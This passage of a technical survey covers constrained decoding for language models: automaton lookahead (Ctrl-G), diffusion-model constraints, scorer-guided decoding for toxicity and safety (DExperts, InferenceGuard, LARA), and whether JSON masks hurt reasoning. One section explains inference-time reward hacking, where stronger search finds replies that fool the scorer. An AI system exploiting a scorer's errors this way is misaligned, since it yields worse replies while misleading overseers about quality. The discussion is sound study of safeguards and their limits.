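Suppose a text must contain "amazing", and the surrogate has just two hidden states, "review" and "report", with each text staying in one state throughout. The chance that any given token is "amazing" is 0.1 in a review and 0.001 in a report. In a review, the completion probability is 0.1 with one token left, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 with two, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 with three. In a report with three tokens left, it is about 0.003. Ctrl-G multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by these estimates,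 so it favours words that suggest a review well before "amazing" has to appear.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect with sentences that had to end with "in the park". Masking produced unrelated words followed by the phrase, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Since H is zero when no valid ending exists, every output meets the rule. The surrogate affects only the choice among valid outputs, and the result departs from the ideal distribution wherever the surrogate's estimates of h differ from the base model's. The base model runs once per token. The extra computation grows with the length of the text, the number of arrows in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues used 32,768 hidden states, which gave the surrogate about 2 billion parameters, and trained it on 5 million texts from a 7-billion-parameter model, TULU2. Enforcing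 a new rule requires a new automaton, but the surrogate doesn't have to be retrained.

In 2024, they compared this system with GPT-4 on 800 story passages. The systems had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, and most tests also required certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. GPT-4 received these requirements as instructions. Three people rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements.

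GPT-4's continuations had a higher average rating than Ctrl-G's (4.40 against 4.08), but they met the requirements only 57% of the time, while Ctrl-G's always did. 92% of Ctrl-G's continuations both met the requirements and scored above 3, compared with 56% of GPT-4's. For filling gaps, these figures were 79% and 24%, and Ctrl-G also had the higher average rating (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these differences is weak evidence about current models.

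The comparison doesn't test closeness to the ideal distribution either. For each passage, both systems generated 128 texts and submitted the most probable one, which is a search for a good text rather than a random draw.

### When required actions are rare

A surrogate that imitates the base model closely can also copy its blind spots. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Meta-Ctrl*, which extends Ctrl-G to planning for household robots. Their rules covered the format of a plan, the final goal and the conditions for each action, such as opening a dishwasher before putting a plate inside. They looked ahead over whole actions instead of tokens, because a single automaton for both the format and the state of the room would have needed about 107 terabytes of memory.

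They tested Llama 3 8B with several kinds of guidance. The trained surrogate had learned from the model's own plans, while the uniform one treated all actions as equally likely. These are the percentages of plans that achieved their goal in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Some tests asked for actions and others for intermediate goals:

| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
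|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without rules | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Rules and search, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Llama with masking | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Llama with the uniform surrogate | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Llama with the trained surrogate | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

The uniform surrogate did slightly better than the trained one on three of the four tests. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this to actions that a task requires but the base model almost never writes. "SLEEP" and "PLUGIN" didn't appear in about 100 million sampled tokens, so the trained surrogate assigned almost no probability to plans containing them, even when the goal required them. More varied training texts raised its score on BEHAVIOR subgoals from 36 to 42 but slightly lowered its scores on the other three tests, and the missing actions still didn't appear.

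A more faithful surrogate therefore does not necessarily give better plans. Training still had some benefit, since plans ran to completion at least as often with the trained surrogate on all four tests. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, the rate was 66% with training and 59% without.

Much of the improvement over plain Llama came from the rules themselves. A simple search through the automaton, without a language model, beat masked Llama on VirtualHome actions and every version of Llama on BEHAVIOR subgoals. Lookahead improved on masking by about 9 points on VirtualHome actions but by almost nothing on VirtualHome subgoals, where the rules left few choices. The rules could also be too strict, since those for BEHAVIOR rejected 17% of the benchmark's own reference plans.

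### Models that write many tokens at once

Diffusion language models fill in a row of blanks rather than writing from left to right. At each step, they predict a token for every remaining blank at once and keep some of the predictions. Because they predict each position independently within a step, checking each position separately doesn't guarantee a valid result. For example, if the output must be a two-character number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is possible in either place, but ".." is invalid.

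The same independence makes an exact correction possible. Suppose the model gives the first position "1" with probability 0.6 and "." with 0.4, and the second position "1" with 0.3 and "." with 0.7. The four combinations are "1." at 0.42, "11" at 0.18, ".1" at 0.12 and ".." at 0.28. Removing ".." and dividing the others by their total, 0.72, gives 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) do this for long texts without listing every combination. They work backwards through the automaton as Ctrl-G does, but need no surrogate because the model's own predictions for one step are simple enough.

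The draw is exact for each step's predictions, but the finished text doesn't follow the model's overall distribution restricted to valid outputs. Dang and Ermon say that sampling from that distribution is still intractable. With the nondeterministic automata they used for SQL, the draw isn't exact even at each step, because a text that can follow several paths through the automaton gets extra weight.

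Working through the positions one by one more than doubled the running time, so Dang and Ermon repeatedly split the text in half and processed the parts in parallel, which cut the extra time to 4%. On a test of function calls in JSON, the method raised the accuracy of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most probable token. When the model sampled tokens instead, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, mainly because 69% of the unconstrained outputs broke the format. On SQL queries and math word problems, there was less room for improvement when the model took the most probable token, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on each.

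## Requirements that only a learned scorer can judge

No program can check toxicity, harmlessness or tone as reliably as it can check JSON syntax. Developers therefore train a model to estimate how well a text meets such a requirement, and use its estimates to shift the base model's probabilities. This can make unwanted text much rarer, but any guarantee applies only to the estimates, which can be wrong.

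### Why no grammar can define harm

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "his", as in "his coat", or "her", which probably begins a description of an assault. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words allows both. A grammar that banned "her" after "grabbed" would also block "he grabbed her suitcase and ran for the train".

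Word lists can keep slurs out of a text, but people can be cruel in ordinary words. Harm can also depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. For example, a dose of medicine that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child.

Developers therefore collect people's judgements and train a model to predict them. Liu and colleagues used online comments that several people had rated. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters marked it as toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. They left out comments that only a minority marked as toxic, although guidance would be most useful for these.

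The trained model, or scorer, replaces the checker, and like the checker it has to judge unfinished text.

### Multiplying two probabilities

Let a be the attribute that the developer wants, such as politeness. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token in a text that will turn out to have it:

p(token | prefix, a) ∝ p(token | prefix) × p(a | prefix + token)

The base model supplies the first factor and the scorer estimates the second. Suppose a reply begins "Honestly, your plan is", and only two tokens can follow:

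| Next token | Base model | Scorer's chance of a polite reply | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| risky | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

"Stupid" becomes much less likely but is still possible. A developer can strengthen the control by raising the scorer's factor to a power. Squaring it lowers the probability of "stupid" to 0.035, but no finite power lowers it to zero.

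This is the rule for the ideal constrained distribution, with the scorer's estimate in place of h, the completion probability. If the scorer were always right, it would give zero to any token that completed an impolite reply, and every output would be polite. But a typical classifier never outputs exactly zero, and it sometimes gives a high score to an impolite reply.

A cut-off that banned every token scoring below 0.5 would remove "stupid", even though the sentence might have continued "stupidly simple, and I love it".

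### From FUDGE to Controlled Decoding

Yang and Klein applied this formula directly in FUDGE (2021). They trained a classifier on the beginnings of texts, labelling each one by whether the whole text had the attribute. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced NADO, which trains a similar auxiliary network on the base model's own samples, using a yes-or-no test of each finished text.

Liu and colleagues' DExperts replaced the classifier with two small language models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. If P⁺ and P⁻ are their next-token probabilities, the new probability is proportional to

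p(token | prefix) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α,

where α sets the strength of control. Suppose the base model gives "her" 0.6 and "his" 0.4, the expert gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the anti-expert gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 1, the products are 0.3 and 1.2, so "her" falls to 0.2. With α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used, it falls to 0.04.

The DExperts experiments used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automated classifier, Perspective API, flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 52.0% of prompts without DExperts and 12.8% with it. Further training of GPT-2 on non-toxic web text lowered the figure only to 36.0%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with DExperts and to 31.2 with the further training, so the two methods reduced fluency by about the same amount.

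People saw a smaller difference in toxicity. When they compared single continuations, they chose DExperts as less toxic only 10% more often than GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent. The toxicity gap was smaller partly because a single continuation is much less likely to be toxic than the worst of 25.

The method did about as well as the best earlier method in the comparison after three minutes of training on one GPU with about 650 toxic comments. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, even though OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

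Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put such methods on a common footing. They start from a reward, r, which scores a finished reply. The value of an unfinished reply, V, is the average reward it would earn if the base model completed it. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

λ × Σ π(v) V(prefix + v) − KL(π‖p),

summed over tokens v. The first term favours tokens that lead to high rewards, the second penalises distance from the base model, and λ sets the balance between them. The solution is

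π\*(v) = p(v | prefix) × e^(λV(prefix + v)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the objective, which becomes log Z − KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. If λV is the logarithm of the scorer's probability, e^(λV) is that probability and the formula becomes the Bayes rule above.

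Nobody can compute V exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute h exactly in general, so Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict V. In the version based on FUDGE, the base model writes complete replies, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from each prefix. In their own version, CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the network's average prediction one token later, so the training replies don't have to come from the base model.

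Controlled Decoding's solution is optimal one token at a time, but not necessarily for whole replies. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a value of 1, so Controlled Decoding leaves their ratio unchanged. The best distribution over whole replies multiplies each reply's probability by e^(λr), where r is the reply's reward. With λ = 1, this gives the first token a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the second a factor of (e⁰ + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2. The second token is better because later choices can steer towards the reward of 2.

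Mudgal and colleagues also describe a version that works in blocks. The base model writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and the process repeats. Ordinary best-of-K writes K whole replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The block version reached the same reward with a K up to ten times smaller, and it can show the user each block as soon as the program chooses it.

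### InferenceGuard's proof and its 91%

None of these methods guarantees that a reply will be harmless. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does claim such a guarantee for its method, InferenceGuard, where "almost surely" means with probability 1. In the paper's tests, however, 91.04% of replies were safe with Alpaca-7B as the base model, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3.

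The method gives every reply a safety budget of 10. A learned cost model scores the text as it grows, and each cost reduces the budget. If the first three costs are 2, 3 and 6, the budget falls to 8, then 5, then −1. This example leaves out the formula's discount factor of 0.999. Once the budget reaches zero, the method treats the reply as infinitely bad, which is stricter than limiting the average cost.

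The proof assumes that some way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost. The one with the lowest expected cost must then have a finite cost too. If it had any positive probability of going over budget, its expected cost would be infinite, so it stays within the budget with probability 1.

The assumption that such a policy exists is easy to satisfy, for example by always giving a harmless refusal. But the theorem applies only to the best policy, and InferenceGuard has to search for one. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each and discards those that seem likely to exceed the budget. It can predict this with a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters trained on five sampled replies per prompt. InferenceGuard then keeps the best quarter and continues from there. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples once more while avoiding the tokens it has already tried, then continues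 with whatever it has, so a reply can finish over budget.

| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, with budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

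The difference between the two models probably comes from how often the search finds an acceptable reply. Beaver had been trained for safety and Alpaca had not. If, for each prompt, Alpaca had a 29% chance of replying safely, 200 samples would almost always include a safe reply. Choosing among 200 samples gave a safe reply only 60% of the time, so for many prompts Alpaca apparently almost never replies safely.

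The gap would close if the program returned a fixed refusal whenever it found nothing within budget, provided the refusal itself was within budget. The rate would then be 100% for any base model, and the proof would not depend on an optimal policy. But Alpaca's users would receive the refusal in about 9% of cases.

Even a safety rate of 100% would show only that the cost model scored every reply as safe. Ji and colleagues count a reply as safe if its total cost is at most 10, and they use the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and grade the result. A harmful reply whose cost it underestimates would therefore go undetected at all three stages. They also assume that costs are never negative, although the average cost they report for InferenceGuard's replies is negative with both base models. This mistaken assumption shouldn't let more harm through, but it can make the method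 reject a reply whose total cost would later have fallen back within the limit.

A reply can also be scored as safe without making sense. When asked how to make someone doubt their self-worth, Alpaca with InferenceGuard answered in part that "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves". Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards for future work.

### Limiting the average harm

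In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim for their method, LARA. It limits the average harm score across replies, but single replies can exceed the limit. LARA scores each reply as r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the harm score, and λ is the weight given to harm.

Suppose one reply has a reward of 5 and a cost of 6, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. With λ = 0, the first reply scores higher, 5 to 3. With λ = 0.6, the value LARA selected for a small Llama model, the second scores higher, 2.4 to 1.4.

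Developers usually set the penalty weight λ by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, for the best distribution over whole replies, the expected violation score never increases as λ rises. A program can therefore find the λ that just meets the limit by repeatedly halving an interval, using replies sampled for a small set of prompts. The chosen λ can be wrong if users send different kinds of prompts.

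This reasoning applies to methods that score whole replies, such as best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues call the token-by-token version a heuristic because it only approximates the best distribution over whole replies.

The tests of LARA used two 3-billion-parameter models. When learned models graded the Llama replies, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any decoding-time method. The token-by-token methods produced replies that were less harmful but also less helpful than the base model's. Safe RLHF, which retrains the weights, did better than every decoding-time method, so for this kind of requirement, leaving the weights unchanged resulted in lower quality.

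The results also depended on the judge. The learned graders rated best-of-N's replies very harmful at λ = 0 and much less harmful at the chosen λ, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same thing, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned graders. That explanation is plausible, but the learned graders come from the same research project as the data used to train LARA's scorers, so they may share that data's gaps.

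### When higher scores mean worse replies

Even if a scorer is right 99% of the time, a program that searches for high scores will also find the replies that the scorer overrates, and the harder it searches, the more often it finds them. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. Rank all the base model's replies by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose the true quality of a reply equals its rank, u, except that the top 1% are worthless replies that happen to fool the scorer. Best-of-n picks a reply of rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true quality is

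∫ u × nuⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹,

with the integral running from 0 to 0.99.

| Replies sampled (n) | Chance of choosing a worthless reply | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

At n = 100 the true quality is lower than with no selection at all, while the average score has risen to 0.99.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as the search intensifies. They describe hacking as inevitable, but their theorem allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the scorer's errors are distributed.

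The rise and fall appeared in experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality, and much smaller scorers were trained to imitate its preferences, in some runs on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Quality peaked and then fell with some of the small scorers, but with others it fell from the start, so ignoring those scorers worked best.

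Because there is at most one turning point, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune can search for the peak, using a sample of replies that have both a score and a true rating. It can also tune two gentler versions of best-of-n. One picks among the n replies at random, favouring those with higher scores. The other, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of replies at random each time. If the scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average score.

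However, HedgeTune requires the true ratings, and people use a scorer because they lack those ratings. For harmlessness, people would have to rate a sample of replies, and the peak could move when the prompts change.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, found the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They used ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to the log-probability of each likely next token. As they gave the score more weight, the average reward kept rising. But at the higher weights, GPT-4 rated the replies at least as good as the base model's less than 40% of the time.

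Limiting each token's reward to 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings of the replies at the higher guidance settings. The limit of 2 worked better, and with it stronger guidance no longer made the replies worse.

Limiting the score protects quality, but it also rules out a guarantee because it limits how far control can lower any reply's probability. If whole replies receive a score r between 0 and B, and control multiplies each reply's probability by e^(λr) and renormalizes, every reply keeps at least e^(−λB) of its original probability. With B = 2 and λ = 1, this is 13.5%, so a harmful reply that the base model writes once in 100 attempts would still appear more than once in 1,000.

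Wang and colleagues use the limited range more efficiently by changing the rewards within it. Suppose the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With λ = 1, using these values as rewards raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%, while using 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. They prove that the best scheme gives the maximum reward to every reply above some threshold and zero to the rest, and in practice they use a smoother version.

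In the main Qwen3-8B test, this raised the average reward from 3.23 with ordinary ARGS to 3.33. GPT-4 rated the new replies at least as good in 66.7% of comparisons, but that figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often they were better. The theory also assumes that the learned score reflects what the user wants, so the method corrects for the base model's habits but not for the scorer's errors.

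Those errors may be large. Wang and colleagues had two public reward models rank the same ten replies to each of 300 prompts. The models disagreed about which reply was better in 40.3% of the pairs of replies, and they chose the same best reply for only 19.7% of the prompts, when random choice would give 10%. Another two models agreed more often, disagreeing on 31.0% of the pairs and choosing the same best reply for 35.7% of the prompts. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste among the people who supplied the training data, but a developer still has to pick one scorer.

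Predicting the score of an unfinished reply adds further error. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Controlled Decoding improved Qwen3-8B but gave no meaningful gain on Llama3-8B-Instruct, even when they changed the reward model, the network and the learning rate, or doubled the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 prompts. Chittepu and colleagues, by contrast, found CD-Q the strongest of the token-by-token methods on their 3-billion-parameter Llama. A value network that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

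### The cost to harmless text

A harmlessness scorer has to run on every prompt, so its mistakes also affect harmless text. Suppose two words in a harmless sentence mean the same, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. One belongs to a minority dialect, and the scorer gives it a score of 0.5 because its training data contained that dialect mostly in comments marked as toxic. The standard word gets a score of 0.95. The formula then lowers the dialect word's probability from 0.5 to 0.34.

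*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) reported this kind of damage. It tested both retraining and decoding-time methods, and found that detoxified models handled African American English and text mentioning minority groups worse, because of misleading correlations in the toxicity data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) also found that reducing measured toxicity made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text written in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still scored a text as toxic.

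These experiments used the much weaker models of 2021, so the size of the damage may differ today. But the damage came from the scorer and its data, which a better base model would not fix. Retraining on the same labels causes similar damage. With control at decoding time, though, a developer who discovers the fault can replace the scorer without retraining the language model.

Benchmarks that never use the dialect would miss this damage, and so would KL divergence unless researchers measured it on text in that dialect.

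### What a developer can still guarantee

A better scorer would reduce all these errors, but a filter separate from the model has limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the hardness results for completion probabilities, this result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often filters fail on ordinary requests. But it rules out a proof that some efficient filter works for every model.

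Developers can still make narrower promises. They can guarantee that no reply they send scores above a limit by checking each finished reply and substituting a fixed refusal if it fails. They can then estimate how often accepted replies are harmful by having people read a random sample. If people find no harm in 1,000 accepted replies, the true rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies with none harmful.

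The estimate holds only for the system and the kind of prompts sampled. A new base model, a stronger setting of λ or a group of users trying to get around the filter would each require a new sample. The raters must also agree on what counts as harm, which is easier for a narrow requirement such as "the reply names no medicine dose" than for a broad one such as "the reply is harmless".

A developer can go further by replacing the broad requirement with one that a program can check. A bank, for example, could use a mask to limit its chatbot to a list of answers its staff have approved, and a learned scorer to choose the most helpful one. The mask guarantees that every reply is on the list, so the scorer's worst mistake is to choose an unhelpful answer from it. But the staff have to judge whether each answer is harmless in every conversation where it might appear, and the chatbot can't answer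 a question they didn't foresee.

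## Whether output constraints lower reasoning accuracy

A mask can guarantee valid JSON, but the model may give more wrong answers than it would in plain text. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how often this happens and why. The argument is hard to settle because most experiments that add a mask also change the prompt, the format or the amount of reasoning the model writes.

### The dispute over JSON

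Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared plain-text answers with two ways of getting JSON. One was an instruction in the prompt. The other was JSON mode, a setting that model providers offer to make the output valid JSON. Two of their reasoning tasks recur throughout the later debate. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words. Last Letter asks for the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". These are the percentages of correct answers:

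| Model and task | Plain text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats hinder reasoning, but their results also suggest other causes. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% without a mask when the prompt asked for JSON with specific fields, but scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini's accuracy from 41.6%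 to 84.9%, probably because it limited the model to the listed options.

With OpenAI's strict schemas, which do use masking, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, compared with 83.1%. The earlier losses of 40 points or more did not recur.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines masking library, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt checked the recorded prompts and found that the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with a worked example in JSON and ran it on Last Letter with and without a mask. The model got 73% right without the mask and 77% with it. With a plain-text prompt, the figures were 66% and 68%.

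The test had 150 questions, so the 4-point gain from masking is six answers and could be due to chance. Kurt's company also has a commercial interest in the result. But anyone who reads the original prompt can see its fault. An independent blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), also called the rebuttal "very compelling" for this model.

Kurt also found that the score depended heavily on the method used to extract the final answer from each reply. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku, which gave a score of 57% on one set of recorded plain-text replies. On the same replies, a strict pattern that accepted only the format requested in the prompt gave 35%, and a looser set of patterns that also accepted answers such as "AAA R" gave 61%.

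### Why a model needs room to reason

A rule that allows only the final answer can limit a model's reasoning, however good the prompt is. Most language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, so they perform a fixed number of successive steps for each token, however long the question is. To do a calculation that needs more steps, they have to write intermediate results and read them back.

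*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. For example, suppose a model must decide whether one can get from point s to point t in a network of one-way streets, and the mask allows only "yes" or "no". The model then has to decide in a single token. This problem is almost certainly outside TC⁰, because otherwise TC⁰ would equal a class called NL, and most researchers believe the two are different.

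The limit disappears if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any step-by-step computation of reasonable length, there is a transformer that can carry it out by writing one token per step before it answers.

The theorem depends only on which outputs are allowed, so a model that follows an instruction to answer in one word has the same limit as a model restricted to one word by a mask. The theorem does not apply to a JSON object with a free-text field for reasoning, because that field can hold as many steps as the model needs.

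Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening mark such as "<<". The mask then applies until the closing ">>", after which the model is free again. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, in which the answer is a formula instead of a number. These are the average accuracies over nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters:

| | Answer only | Reasoning first |
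|---|---|---|
| No mask | 27.0% | 31.6% |
| Mask on the formula | 28.3% | 36.7% |

Masking answer-only replies did not reduce accuracy on average, so their lower accuracy came from the missing reasoning. Masking helped more when the model reasoned first. The mask enforced syntax and also restricted each formula to variables in the question, and this restriction produced part of the gain.

CRANE gives up some of the guarantee in return, because the mask never starts if the model doesn't write the opening mark. This may be one reason 12% of the formulas from the largest model, QwQ-32B, were still invalid.

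### Writing a free draft first

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute lower accuracy to the mask itself. At each step, masking divides the probability of every allowed token by α, the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens. The masked distribution therefore has a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the base model's. Suppose a reply must start with "{", but the model gives that token a probability of 1% and favors "The". Forcing "{" produces a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of these divergences over the reply a projection tax.

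The weights and the rule are fixed, but α also depends on the text already in the context. Draft-conditioned constrained decoding therefore has the model answer freely first, then adds this draft to the context and generates the final reply under the mask. If the draft raises the probability of "{" to 90%, the penalty for the first token falls to 0.1 nats. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, the draft raised the average allowed mass from 0.46 to 0.82.

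In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. Under the mask, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it correctly answered 14. The required JSON had only an answer field, so the draft was also the only place the model could write out its steps.

Their larger tests on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, used JSON with a field for the reasoning steps. Drafting still raised accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over six models and four tasks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Generating the draft added only about 13% to the running time on a 7-billion-parameter model.

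Part of the gain came from the model generating more text. When Reddy and colleagues limited a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 600 tokens in total, drafting raised its MATH500 score from 14.0% to 17.4%, compared with a rise from 15.0% to 38.2% without the limit. In the four models for which they report this, the second stage also turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong or invalid final replies.

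It is less clear that low probability on the allowed tokens caused the original errors. Forcing a "{" adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence from the model's unmasked distribution, but it doesn't necessarily change the answer that follows. Reddy and colleagues prove that masking can change expected accuracy by at most √(KL/2), counting only valid replies as correct. Once the total divergence reaches 2 nats, this bound is 1 and doesn't rule out any change in accuracy. The bound also applies to both gains and losses.

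For direct evidence, they compared replies to a plain prompt, replies to a prompt that described the JSON, and masked replies. They counted a right answer in any format, and found that the mask did most of the damage. But their main results, which require valid JSON as well, show something different. Here are the MATH500 percentages from both:

| Model | Plain prompt, any format | JSON prompt, any format | JSON prompt, valid JSON only | JSON prompt and mask | Draft, then mask |
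|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The mask lowers the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23 points when answers in any format count, but not when only valid JSON counts. Apparently, about a third of the model's correct answers without the mask were in broken or unfinished JSON, and masking repaired the format but did not keep the answers correct. Developers whose software can read untidy replies would do better without this mask, while those who need valid JSON would do better with a draft.

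Reddy and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model that thinks at length before it answers. It scored 63.2% in free text but only 51.2% when they masked just the final answer. Passing its reasoning to a second model as a draft raised the score to 62.6%. Both the 51.2% and the 62.6% came from masked replies, so masking alone can't explain the gap between them. It must come from how the final stage used the reasoning, or from the change of model.

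### Constraining how a model reviews its mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, applied a mask to an intermediate step, the model's diagnosis of its own mistake. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, it wrote a diagnosis and tried again, up to five times. It wrote the diagnosis either freely or under a mask that made it choose one of five error types and add a correction rule.

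Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 50% with free diagnoses to 38% with masked ones. The masked version missed 23 questions that the free version answered correctly, and correctly answered 11 that the free version missed. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). This is weak evidence that masking lowers accuracy, and the true loss could be close to zero or more than 20 points.

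The choice of questions weakens the comparison further. Zhou picked 55 questions that free diagnosis had solved after a first failure and 45 that it had never solved, so the selection depended on the results of one of the two methods being compared. The experiment also changed both the content and the form of the diagnosis, and it had no condition in which the model saw the same five error types in its prompt but wrote without a mask.

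In 96 of 100 first attempts, the model chose "formatting mismatch" as its diagnosis, and for 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of tries. The diagnosis was sometimes right. For one question, the expected answer was "three centuries", and the grader had rejected "Three". The masked diagnosis included an instruction to write "Three centuries", which the grader accepted, while the free version kept answering "Three". But a model that attributes every failure to formatting never checks its reasoning for mistakes, and a short menu of errors makes it easy to keep choosing the same one.

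### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies wrongly attributed the effects of prompts and formats to the mask. They prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't make a correct answer less likely.

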